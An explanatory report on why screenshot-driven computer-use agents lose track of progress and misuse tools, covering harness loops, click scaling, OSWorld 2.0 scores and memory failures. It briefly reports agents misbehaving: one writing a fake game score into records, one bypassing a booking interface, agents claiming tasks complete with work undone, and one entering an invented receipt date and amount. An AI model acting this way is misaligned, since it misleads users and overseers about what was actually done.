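# Why AI agents that work from screenshots and camera images lose track of tasks and misuse tools, and which harnesses help

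## How an agent works from images, and what a coding agent gets instead

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by having a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, choose one action after another. Some agents work mainly through text. A coding agent, for example, reads files, runs commands and reads their output. Other agents work from images. A computer-use agent operates ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard, working from pictures of the screen, and similar agents play video games or steer robots from camera frames. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 computer-use agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and found that the field is moving from text observations toward images. Agents that work from images often lose track of how far a task has got and use their tools badly, largely because of what the model receives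 after each action.

### Model, harness and turn

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small units of text (often fragments of words), and produces more tokens. It cannot click a button or open a file on its own, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out these actions. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out any action requested in the reply, and feeds the result back to the model. Each such request is a tool call.

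Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model's reply is either a final message to the user or a tool call, for example a request to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the earlier input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. One round of observing, deciding and acting is a turn, and a turn may contain several tool calls. (Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer.)

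The meaning of "harness" also varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word only for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls, and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The broader sense, which covers both, is more useful for comparing agents, because a change to a tool description can matter as much as a change to the loop.

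The context window is the limited number of tokens a model can take into account at once, input and output together. Codex resends the whole conversation with every call, so the model works only from what the harness puts in the window. Its knowledge of the task state (what it has done, what it has learned, what remains and which constraints still hold) also comes from the window. If part of the task state drops out, the model can recover it only by looking again or reading a note.

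### One turn on a screen

When a harness captures a desktop of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the screenshot may be too large for the model. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude processes an image in tiles of 28 by 28 pixels, each tile uses one token, and each model has a limit on image size. For models with the lower limit, the screenshot has to shrink to 1,456 by 819 pixels, which makes 52 columns and 30 rows of tiles, or 1,560 tokens. Models from Claude 4.7 onward can take the screenshot at full size, which uses 2,691 tokens.

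The model then replies with an action and, for a click, a position. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to screen control, lists 17 tools, including clicks, drags, scrolling, typing, key presses, waiting and a zoom that returns one region of the screen at full resolution. If the model requests a left click at (364, 273), those numbers are pixels in the shrunken picture, so the harness has to multiply them by 1,920/1,456, about 1.32, and click at (480, 360) on the real screen. Without that step, the click lands 116 pixels too far left and 87 too high. Every later click also lands too far left and too high, by an amount that grows with distance from the top left corner. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide warns that assuming the wrong image limit also shifts every position, without any error message.

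Next the harness passes the click to the operating system and reports back. Anthropic considers a short text such as "OK" a sufficient reply for most actions. That "OK" means only that the harness sent the click, so a click on a greyed-out button, or on the blank strip beside the right button, produces the same reply. The harness returns an error when it could not carry out the action, for example because the position was outside the display.

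The harness waits for the software to react. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click, and the model can request a longer pause, for example while an application loads. The harness then sends the next screenshot, either automatically or at the model's request, and a new turn begins. OpenAI advises developers to return a screenshot after each group of actions. This grouping is called batching. If the model sends a click, some typing and a screenshot request together, it chooses what to type before seeing where the click landed.

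A game harness runs the same loop with button presses in place of clicks, and a robot's turn works similarly. In one common arrangement, the harness sends the model a camera frame and a floor map. The robot's navigation software draws the map from sensor data and marks the robot's estimated position on it. The model then calls a tool to turn 30 degrees, drive half a metre, or go to a point on the map. Conventional control software runs the motors, and the harness returns a new frame with a few words such as "arrived" or "path blocked". The camera shows only what is in front of it. Wheels slip, so a command to turn 90 degrees may produce a turn of 85 while the harness still returns "done", and the marker on the map can drift away from the robot's actual position.

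### What comes back to a coding agent

A coding agent runs the same loop, but its harness returns text that programs produced. In Anthropic's *Bash tool* guide, the harness returns everything a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) printed, with error messages in the place where they occurred. A mistyped command returns "command not found" and an attempt to open a forbidden file returns "Permission denied", so the output includes the cause of the failure.

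Many harnesses add the exit status, a number that every program returns when it ends, by convention 0 for success. Microsoft documents a format with separate fields for printed output, errors and exit status. Anthropic's minimal example omits the number, so a command that prints nothing returns an empty reply, and the agent has to request the status separately. The meaning of the number also depends on the program. The comparison program `diff` exits with 1 when two files differ, which is often the expected result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treats a 1 from `diff` as a valid result and a 1 from most other programs as a failure.

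Edits to files are stricter still. To change a passage in Claude Code, the model supplies the old text and the new text, and the harness rejects the edit unless the old text matches the file exactly, including spaces. If the passage appears more than once, the model must either quote more of the surrounding text or specify that every occurrence should change. After a successful edit, Anthropic's *Text editor tool* returns a reply such as "Successfully replaced text at exactly one location." The agent can then use a diff to list the changed lines, or run the project's tests, which print the name of each test that failed.

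A coding agent can also return to earlier results. Files that a command creates remain available to later commands. When a successful command prints too much, Claude Code gives the model a preview and the path of a file that holds the output, so the agent can search it forty turns later.

### One spreadsheet row, by script and by mouse

Suppose a manager's email discusses two expense claims and approves one, a train fare of 86.40. The agent has to add that claim to a spreadsheet of approved claims, which has a heading and 212 rows. The spreadsheet is a CSV file, which is plain text with one line per row and commas between the columns. In the two tables, "knows" means that the information has reached the context window.

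A coding agent might do it like this:

| Action | What the harness returns | What the agent now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Count the lines and print the last three | 213, and three rows of text | The size of the file, the order of the columns, how the file writes dates |
| Search the file for the claim | Nothing printed, exit status 1 | The claim is not there yet |
| Copy the file, then append the row | Nothing printed, exit status 0 | The commands ran without error |
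| Compare the copy with the file | One added line, number 214, with its text | The saved file has exactly one new row, and nothing else changed |

If the old final line had lacked a line break, the new row would have continued on the same line. The exit status would still have been 0, but the comparison in the last step would show the error.

A computer-use agent, with the same file open in a spreadsheet program such as LibreOffice Calc, goes a longer way round:

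| Action | What the harness returns | What the agent now knows |
|---|---|---|
| Take a screenshot | A picture of the first few dozen rows | The file name, the columns, the top of the list |
| Press Ctrl+End to jump to the last row | "OK" | The harness sent the keys |
| Take a screenshot | A picture of the last rows | The last filled row looks like 213, if the agent has read the small type correctly |
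| Click the first cell of row 214 | "OK" | The harness sent a click; which cell received it is unknown |
| Type the three values, with Tab between them | "OK" | The keystrokes went somewhere |
| Take a screenshot | A picture with the values in a new row | The row is on the screen, apparently in the right place |
| Press Ctrl+S to save | "OK" | Nothing yet about the file |
| Take a screenshot | A dialog box asking which file format to use | The program has not saved the file |
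| Click the button that keeps CSV | "OK" | The harness sent a click |
| Take a screenshot | The sheet, without the dialog box | The file is probably saved |

By the end, this agent has not checked whether the claim was already in the list. To do so, it would have to scroll through 212 rows or open the program's search box, which takes more clicks and screenshots.

The script has limits too. If someone has the sheet open, their window keeps showing the old version, and a careless save from it could erase the new row. The script also needs a file it can reach. Many web portals, games and kitchens don't provide one, which is a large part of why people build agents that work from images.

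### Four differences

A screenshot shows only what the software is drawing at that moment. It leaves out rows further down the sheet, the contents of the saved file and the database behind a web page. Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a successful booking, when the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. In OpenAI's own desktop demonstration, the on-screen editor saves a note, and separate code likewise reads the file before reporting success. A coding agent also sees only part of the state, the part it asked to print, but it can request any other part by name. An agent working from the screen has to navigate to that part, which replaces its previous view.

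Screenshots also use far more tokens than text. The three rows that the script printed come to perhaps sixty tokens, while a single screenshot at the reduced size takes 1,560, and the mouse version needed five screenshots. The price is small at first, since a full-size screenshot costs about a cent at the $4 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. But the harness normally resends earlier screenshots with each new request, so in a long task they take up more and more of the context window. Text can also use many tokens if an agent prints an entire log, but a coding agent can limit the output to the lines it needs. An agent working from the screen usually has to see the whole screen before it can tell where to zoom.

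The screen can also change while the model is composing its reply. A page may finish loading or a notification may push a button down, and the click goes to where the button used to be. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, distinguishes these visual changes from changes to the task itself, such as an email that arrives midway with a new instruction. Files can also change while a coding agent is working, but an edit in Claude Code includes the text to be replaced and fails if that text is gone, whereas a click specifies only a position. A harness can reduce the risk of a misplaced click. In one OpenAI sample, the program checks immediately before clicking that the position still falls on the permitted control.

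Finally, an agent that works from the screen has to aim its clicks. Anthropic describes the positions Claude gives as approximate, and its guide to screen control lists spreadsheets among the known difficulties, since selecting one cell can take special mouse actions and complicated operations can take several attempts. A coding agent that works on the spreadsheet file avoids this problem because it can refer to a line by its number. An agent on the screen can avoid some of the aiming by using the keyboard, as it did to jump to the last row. Where it does have to click, Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* treats accuracy as fundamental, because if clicks miss, forms stay empty and nothing that depends on them works.

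### Losing track and misusing tools

An agent loses track of progress when its account of the task state no longer matches the real one. In the spreadsheet example, it might add the same claim twice, stop before saving the file, or, after many turns, forget that the manager approved only one of the two claims. It could make any of these mistakes even if every click were perfect.

An agent misuses tools when it calls the wrong one, gives it the wrong input or calls it at the wrong time. For example, it may scroll through hundreds of rows instead of searching, click the wrong row and overwrite somebody else's claim, or type before responding to an open dialog box.

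Misusing a tool can also make an agent lose track of its task. If an agent misses the button in a save dialog and assumes it clicked it, from the next turn on it has a false belief about whether the file is saved. The record of a run can also make a harness error look like a model error. If the harness scales positions wrongly, the log shows the model repeatedly clicking beside its targets, although the model may have given the right position every time.

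## How much worse agents do through images than through text

In June 2026, the best agent on *OSWORLD 2.0* finished about 20% of tasks. Newer models finish 30% to 40%. The share of the shortfall caused by images is harder to establish, because text agents also fail on long tasks, and the same models currently get similar scores on a hard text benchmark.

### Tasks and scoring

The benchmark's 108 tasks run on a real desktop, with programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP, and on 31 websites that XLANG Lab built as stand-ins for email, banking, team chat and similar services. The median task takes a skilled person an estimated 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. To estimate human times, two annotators each gave a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints. Claude Opus 4.7, at its highest thinking setting, averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared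 with about 30 for agents on the original OSWorld.

One of the tasks is an expense claim for a conference trip. The agent has to follow a reimbursement guide, find the receipts in an email inbox, match them to charges in a bank account and copy the traveller's employee number from an earlier claim. One receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes as well as the total, so the agent could copy the wrong number. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain, and the agent can ask a simulated user about missing evidence. In one run the researchers describe, the agent submitted the claim on its 492nd turn, with errors in the location for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments.

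After the agent stops, grading programs check the final state of the machine against a list of checkpoints, which averages 27 per task and gives more weight to the more important ones. A language model grades what programs can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. The binary score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passed, and the partial score is the average credit. That expense claim earned 0.76 in partial credit but failed under the binary score.

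### Scores in June 2026

Every model worked from screenshots and could take at most 500 turns per task. The first three in the table could also batch their tool calls.

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
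| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

Opus 4.8 had finished 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the older benchmark. MiniMax M3's score fell further, from about 75% on the older tasks, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, to under 5% on the new ones.

A finished task earns full credit, so the two scores for Opus 4.8 imply that it averaged about 43% on the tasks it did not finish. At $72 per task attempted, each finished task cost about $350.

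Extra turns mostly added partial credit. The *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, hosted by the data company Snorkel AI, lists scores at limits of 150, 300 and 500 turns. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of the tasks at all three limits. Opus 4.7, sending one call per turn, finished 4.6% at 150 turns, 13% at 300 and 13.9% at 500, while its partial score rose from 20% to 40% and then to 49%.

### Scores since June

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives it a partial score of 72.6% on the "offline set" of OSWorld 2.0, the subset of tasks that work without internet access. This score is comparable to the 54.8% for Opus 4.8, but only loosely, because the tasks differ and OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark. The 20.6% is a different measure. On the same subset, OpenAI's table lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gaps are small. The table has no binary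 score.

The research organisation Epoch AI charts the binary score for this benchmark, whereas the tracking site Steel.dev ranks models by partial score. Steel.dev's list of late November 2026 mixes runs by the benchmark's creators, by their partners and by the companies that sell the models. These are some of the scores that Steel.dev and Snorkel AI list:

| Agent or model | Where the score comes from | Binary score | Partial score |
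|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular, which sells the agent | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, which makes the model | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

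The order depends on the column. Simular's agent earned more partial credit than Muse Spark and finished fewer tasks.

Differences of a few points mean little here. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same thinking setting, with binary scores 13 points apart, and doesn't say how the runs differed. Anthropic first reported a partial score of 70.6% for Opus 5, then 75.4% when it launched Fable 5.1, according to the software vendor Vellum. That difference of about five points probably came from changes to the tasks and grading or from chance. XLANG Lab advises comparing scores only within one release of the benchmark. Still, the best binary scores have risen from 20.6% to between 31% and 44% in a few months, and changes in grading are unlikely to explain all of that. Clark predicted this rise in July because the best scores on the older benchmark had risen from about 30% to about 75% in a year.

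### Length

XLANG Lab also broke the June scores down by how long a task takes a person. These are the binary scores of four models:

| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
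| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is less dramatic than it looks because it covers only 17 tasks, and a model that finishes 5% of such tasks on average would score zero about four times in ten. The trend is still clear, although this breakdown leaves out Opus 4.8, the best model of the time.

Longer tasks alone could explain much of the drop in scores from the older benchmark to the new one, because small errors compound. If every tool call carries the same independent risk of a mistake that ruins the task, an agent that finishes 83.5% of 30-call tasks has a risk of about 0.6% per call. Opus 4.8 averaged 190 calls per task on OSWorld 2.0 when it sent them one at a time. At that risk it would finish about 32% of the tasks, but it finished 18.5%. By this estimate, length accounts for roughly four-fifths of the drop.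 The estimate is crude, since agents can repair some mistakes and each step of the new tasks is also harder.

Text agents break down on long tasks too. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models in four areas: websites, operating systems, databases and robot-style manipulation. The operating-system agents used shell commands and the database agents used SQL, so the agents in those two areas worked in text.

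They measured task length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 counts as eight actions, however many an agent actually takes. A plain count of tool calls would make a short task look long if an agent repeated a failing action fifty times.

They then lengthened tasks in two ways. The first added steps that no agent could skip, such as extra permission checks in an operating-system task. The second joined separate tasks into one, whose length was the sum of the parts, H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ, plus an allowance for switching between parts and checking that one had not disturbed another.

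Performance fell as tasks got longer, and planning errors and forgotten information made up more of the failures. Some failures look just like those of agents that work from screens. In one, a shell command failed with a permission error and the agent carried on as if it had worked. Another agent kept using old column names in its database queries after the columns had been renamed. A language model assigned the causes, and on a check of 40 runs it agreed well with human labels (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two people labelling the same runs agreed less well, at 0.61, so the categories are somewhat blurry.

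Wang and colleagues also argue that agents don't all start failing at the same task length. A robot-style agent may move one block reliably but fail completely when the task needs three moves in sequence, while a web agent handles three steps easily. The kind of work therefore matters as well as its length, so images may cause some failures regardless of length.

### Images

The most direct way to isolate the effect of images would be to give one model the same tasks through screenshots and through text, with everything else unchanged. OSWorld 2.0 offers only indirect evidence, because every model worked from screenshots.

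Comparing benchmarks suggests that the gap is modest, but it doesn't show that an agent would do equally well if the same job came as a file instead of a screen. Benchmark designers choose tasks that current models find hard, so similar scores partly reflect similar choices. Snorkel AI's site also lists Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Opus 5 completes 42.7% of them, compared with 31.4% or 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol completes 34.6%, compared with 27.3%. Scores on the older benchmarks were also similar. Snorkel AI's write-up of a September 2026 talk on *OSWORLD 2.0* puts the top agents at 84% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, about where Opus 4.8 stood on the older desktop tasks.

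XLANG Lab sees the strongest sign that screens pose a separate problem for agents in the tasks that people find easy. It counted a task as easy for people if it takes them under half an hour, and as easy for agents if five models averaged more than 70% partial credit. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for them, with average credit below 30%. The researchers blame demands that people barely notice, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the page or checking by eye that an edited video looks right. By contrast, the evaluation group METR found that agents' success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take a person. On OSWorld 2.0, agents took more turns on tasks that take people longer, but their success depended less on human time, and XLANG Lab concludes that the trend from software transfers only partly.

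That 11.1% is weak evidence for the conclusion. The published percentages fit a group of nine tasks, one easy for agents and four hard. The average also includes two weak models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which pull most tasks below the 70% line. The 25 tasks under 45 minutes are better evidence, and the strongest model in the table above failed those three times in four. But they are longer than the two-minute chores of the older benchmark, so length also contributes to this result.

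However, a comparison of two models on OSWorld 2.0 suggests that misread screens may not be the main obstacle. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 see only screenshots, but they can open a terminal window and type commands into it. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or direct calls to a program's internals in 77 of the 108 tasks, against 15 for Opus 4.7, which divided its effort about evenly between code and the mouse. GPT-5.5 had trouble reading the screen or hitting targets on it in 22 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 50, according to a count that a language model made and people checked. Yet GPT-5.5 finished 14 tasks and Opus 4.7 finished 15. XLANG Lab warns against drawing causal conclusions from these profiles, since the models differ in much besides their habits. Still, if misread screens were the main obstacle, GPT-5.5 should have finished more tasks than Opus 4.7.

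The two models failed in different ways on a task that required recording approved purchases in a workbook while chat messages kept changing the rules. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 worked through the interface and kept the workbook intact, but it missed an approval that arrived late.

Tasks that call for visual precision were not much harder than the rest either. On the 45 tasks labeled this way, GPT-5.5 received 51.2% partial credit, slightly above its overall 49.5%, and Opus 4.7 received 43.9%, about five points below its average.

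Overall, the evidence favours length as the larger cause, though the two are hard to separate because working through a screen makes a job longer. The spreadsheet row that took four commands by script took ten actions by mouse. If each action has some chance of going wrong, an agent that needs more actions for the same job will fail more often, even if it reads every screenshot correctly.

### The dispute over whether computer use is solved

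There is a strong case that short tasks are "largely solved". Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the top agent system at 90.2%. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's measurements are consistent with his claim. In a simulation of response times, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on the offline subset of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median task in the full benchmark takes a skilled person about 96 minutes. But an agent also finishes sooner if it leaves part of the work undone, and Astra's score of 72.6% means it left a good deal undone.

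Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argued the opposite in July. The company, which is building its own computer-use model, cited the 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and a best score of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks. It mainly objects that agents mostly avoid the interface. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the address where the site sends bookings, and submitted the reservation there. In a task that involved playing a game, Opus 4.7 tried to write a score of 150 into the game's records. Steelman Labs argues that models resort to these workarounds because they can't click well, since clicking would otherwise be easier. It calls larger models and more tokens a dead end and proposes a separate, fast component to handle the mouse.

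The examples are accurate, but the company overstates how common they are when it writes that agents bypassed most tasks instead of solving them as intended. In XLANG Lab's own count, which also covers forced shutdowns of programs and changes to system settings, GPT-5.5 went around the visible interface in 27 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45, about a third of the runs. Ordinary scripting is much more common, and few users would object to a script that edits their spreadsheet correctly. Going around the interface is a problem when it skips a check the interface would have made, or when the software can only be operated through the interface.

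Later scores also count against the "dead end" claim. Since July, general models in much the same loop of screenshots and tool calls have raised the best binary score on OSWorld 2.0 by at least half. Snorkel AI now lists a score of 38.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Agents' Last Exam. Costs also seem to be falling. Simular reports $15.70 per task for its agent, which comes to about $56 per finished task, compared with $350 for Opus 4.8 in June.

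Much of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as solved. For a short task that a person can check at a glance, a success rate near 90% is useful. An hour of expense work is different because one wrong field can invalidate the claim, and the agent often doesn't flag the error. In about four-fifths of the June runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent stopped or said the task was complete while important work remained or without checking the result well enough. A user who can't tell those runs from the successful ones has to check all of them.

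## Why screenshots do not show how far a task has got

An agent that stops too early has misjudged its progress, and the current screenshot often doesn't reveal the mistake because different stages of a task can look the same on screen. Earlier screenshots usually drop out of the context window as new ones arrive, leaving the agent with only what the model wrote about them.

### Different stages, same picture

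*AndroTMem* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone task in which the agent has to compare the price of AirPods Pro 2 headphones in two shopping apps, JD and Taobao, put the cheaper pair in the cart and share it. In the example, JD charges 1,249 and Taobao 1,329. Suppose the agent switches apps through the phone's home screen. It sees that screen three times, identical except for the clock, and should open JD the first time, Taobao the second and JD again the third.

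An agent that chose actions from the screenshot alone would have to follow the same rule each time it saw the same screen. If it always opened JD, it would never learn Taobao's price. Its best strategy would be to open JD at random two times in three, which would get all three choices right only 2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 of the time, about 15%. The JD product page poses the same problem, because the agent should read the price and leave on one visit but press the cart button on the next.

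*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) divides the state of a desktop into what is visible, hidden application state (such as the clipboard or unsaved changes), saved files, running programs, and the context of the task, including any corrections from the user. A screenshot o is a function of the state s, written o = R(s), that leaves most of the state out. For example, the only visible difference between a saved and an unsaved document may be one character in the title bar.

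If two states produce the same screenshot but call for different actions, no rule that chooses an action from the screenshot alone can be right in both. The best action then depends on the history as well as the screenshot.

Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) defines computer-use tasks this way. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives an observation, here a screenshot, instead of the state. A standard result is that the agent doesn't need its whole history to act well, because an up-to-date estimate of the current state is enough. For the headphones, that estimate is a few facts: the two prices, and whether the cart already holds a pair. A few lines of text with the right facts could replace every earlier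 screenshot.

A log of past actions does little to show how far a task has got. An entry such as "click (x, y)" gives almost no information about what the click achieved, as Deng, Ju and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation*.

### Repetitive work

Repetitive work produces many screens that look alike. Wu and colleagues built 100 such tasks in 12 environments. Examples include entering receipts into an expense report, marking a class's exam papers and claiming on travel insurance. Each task starts with some preparation, continues through a series of similar items, and ends with actions such as filling in a summary or emailing the form. Most take a person between 50 and 200 steps. The best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer use, finished 11.5% of the tasks, and the other seven each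 finished less than 3%. Five people who had not helped build the tasks finished 82.6%.

Ordinary mistakes explain much of that gap, since GPT-5.4 got only 51% of the individual items entirely right. But the agents also lost track of the items. They worked in no fixed order, which made it hard to check that they had covered everything, and they often declared the task complete with items still to do. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered two of the five supporting documents and moved on to emailing the form. It attached nothing, typed the subject into the address field and never sent the message.

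Agents sometimes stop early because the screen looks the same at different points in a task. For example, an expense site may display "Invoice submitted successfully" after each invoice, which an agent can take to mean that the whole report is done. The message is the same after the first invoice as after the last, so the agent can tell whether it has finished only if it has kept count.

A filled-in form also looks finished whether or not its values are true. In one run, an agent built on GPT-5 pressed the prominent "Upload Receipt" button before opening any receipt, then filled in an invented date and amount.

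Wu and colleagues tried taking the counting away from this GPT-5 agent by having a coordinating agent list the items and hand each one to a fresh agent, which worked on the same desktop but had no record of earlier agents' mistakes. The share of items completed correctly fell from 25% to 16%. In one expense report, the fifth agent removed receipts it should have left alone, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth saw every amount already filled in and only the upload button left to press, so it uploaded its receipt and reported success, which was a reasonable conclusion from the screen alone.

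Giving the agent a demonstration helped more. The researchers recorded a person doing a few items, put a text outline of the recording into the agent's instructions, and supplied the matching screenshots at each step. With this demonstration and no coordinating agent, the same GPT-5 agent completed 41% of items correctly, compared with 81% for people.

### Putting screenshots in order

A model that could judge progress from a screenshot should be able to tell which of two screenshots came first. Deng and colleagues gave three agents pairs of screenshots from the same task and asked for the order. Accuracy was high when the screenshots were one step apart and fell steeply as the gap widened. They attribute the errors to repeated screens, especially the home screen, and to unfamiliar ones such as deep menus, where the model doesn't know what usually comes before or after.

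A person might find nearly the opposite, since a blank form and a finished one are easy to put in order. The later of two neighbouring screenshots probably shows the effect of one action, whereas two distant ones may have nothing in common.

Deng and colleagues conclude that screenshots don't record progress well enough. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because the models may have missed evidence that was in the screenshots.

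Pillai and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a harder test that helps separate the two explanations. They recorded people doing office work on Linux desktops and took three screenshots from each recording, seconds or minutes apart. They kept a set only if a human reviewer agreed that the screenshots could go in only one order. Each model received the three screenshots in shuffled order. In 105 of the 463 sets, one screenshot came from a different recording, and the model had to pick it out and order the other two. The models were not told which kind of set they had, so a random guess would be right one time in twelve.

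Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best exact scores, 65.1% on the ordinary sets and 65.7% on the sets with a stray picture. Claude Opus 4.8 picked out the stray picture 97.1% of the time but got the whole answer right on only 51.4% of those sets. Ordering the two remaining pictures at random would have given about 48.6%, so the model could tell which pictures belonged to the task but did little better than chance at putting them in order.

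Extra help made little difference. Telling the models what the task was raised their average success at spotting the stray picture by 6.9 points but lowered their score on the ordinary sets by 2.2. A higher reasoning setting changed scores by at most 4.5 points. Two weaker models, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, made 38% to 46% of their errors by repeating the order in which the pictures arrived.

The reviewers had discarded ambiguous sets, so the pictures did contain the answer, yet even the best model missed it about a third of the time. This suggests that agents overlook evidence of progress that is on the screen, which better models may fix. But some facts about progress are not on the screen at all, so better vision will not help agents find them.

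Keystrokes can leave only faint evidence on the screen. Pillai and colleagues also gave models the screen just before and just after a single action and asked what the action had been. The models recognised clicks well, but the best model named the right keys for only 46.4% of keyboard commands, which include shortcuts such as the one for saving a file.

### How many screenshots fit

Pillai and colleagues chose three pictures partly because model providers' designs and benchmarks such as OSWorld mostly give the model three. The reason for such a low number is arithmetic. A desktop screenshot takes a Claude model 1,560 tokens shrunk or 2,691 at full size, and Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on *OSWORLD 2.0* when it sent them one at a time. If each call returns one screenshot, the totals are:

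| | Shrunken | Full size |
|---|---|---|
| All 318 screenshots | 496,080 tokens | 855,738 tokens |
| The last three only | 4,680 tokens | 8,073 tokens |
| Screenshots that would fill a window of 200,000 tokens | 128 | 74 |

A context window of 200,000 tokens would overflow well before the middle of the task. A window of a million tokens could hold all 318 screenshots at full size, but Opus 4.7 also produced about 150,000 tokens per task, which brings the total to just over a million before counting the instructions and tool descriptions.

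Cost is a second reason to drop screenshots. Because the harness resends the window on every turn, an agent that kept everything would send one screenshot on the first turn, two on the second and 318 on the last, for a total of 50,721. Even at the shrunken size, that is 79 million tokens, or about $316 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million. An agent that kept only the last three would send 951 screenshots, for about $6. Providers charge less for input that repeats from one request to the next, which makes the difference smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

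The window holds three screenshots, so on its last turn the agent can see less than 1% of what it has looked at. A page it read on turn 9 is no longer in the window by turn 12, whereas a coding agent that lost a file this way could print it again.

Keeping every screenshot does not fully solve the problem, even when they all fit in the context window. The *AndroTMem* test set contains 1,069 Android tasks across 50 apps. The tasks average 32 steps and run to at most 65, which is short enough for a large window. Shi and colleagues tested ten models with either the full sequence of past screenshots and actions or a short text summary that the model had written from it. Nine of the ten completed more tasks with the summary. The gain was small for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash (55.2% to 56.4%), and large for a small one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (16.0% to 42.4%). Shi and colleagues think the full sequence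 buries a few important facts under many irrelevant screens.

### What survives in writing

Once a screenshot has dropped out of the context window, only the text the model wrote about it remains. XLANG Lab found that agents on its benchmark often store what they have learned only in their reasoning, which may also be compressed, and that facts from early in the task are gone by the time the agent needs them. Compression requires choosing which details to keep before anyone knows what later steps will require. For example, a note may record that the agent "read the account codes" without including the codes themselves.

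Shi and colleagues sort the resulting failures into five kinds:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State loss | The agent no longer has a fact that it read earlier | It has to send a friend the title of a video, and sends a message with the title missing or cut short |
| State mis-binding | The agent attaches a fact to the wrong thing | It puts the Taobao headphones in the cart, although JD's are cheaper |
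| Context drift | The agent misjudges which stage it has reached | It has posted a comment on a song and should now copy it, but starts to comment again |
| Unverified progress | The agent goes on without confirming that a step has succeeded | It adds the headphones to the cart a second time |
| Interruption handling failure | The agent doesn't recover from something unexpected | A pop-up or a permission request throws it off course |

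The worked examples also suggest that short summaries record completed steps more reliably than exact text or prices. The agents that worked from the full sequence commented twice and filled the cart twice. A summary prevented both mistakes, because the agent only needed to know that a step was done, as in "comment posted". It did not prevent the cut-off title, which depended on exact text, or the wrong cart, which depended on two exact prices.

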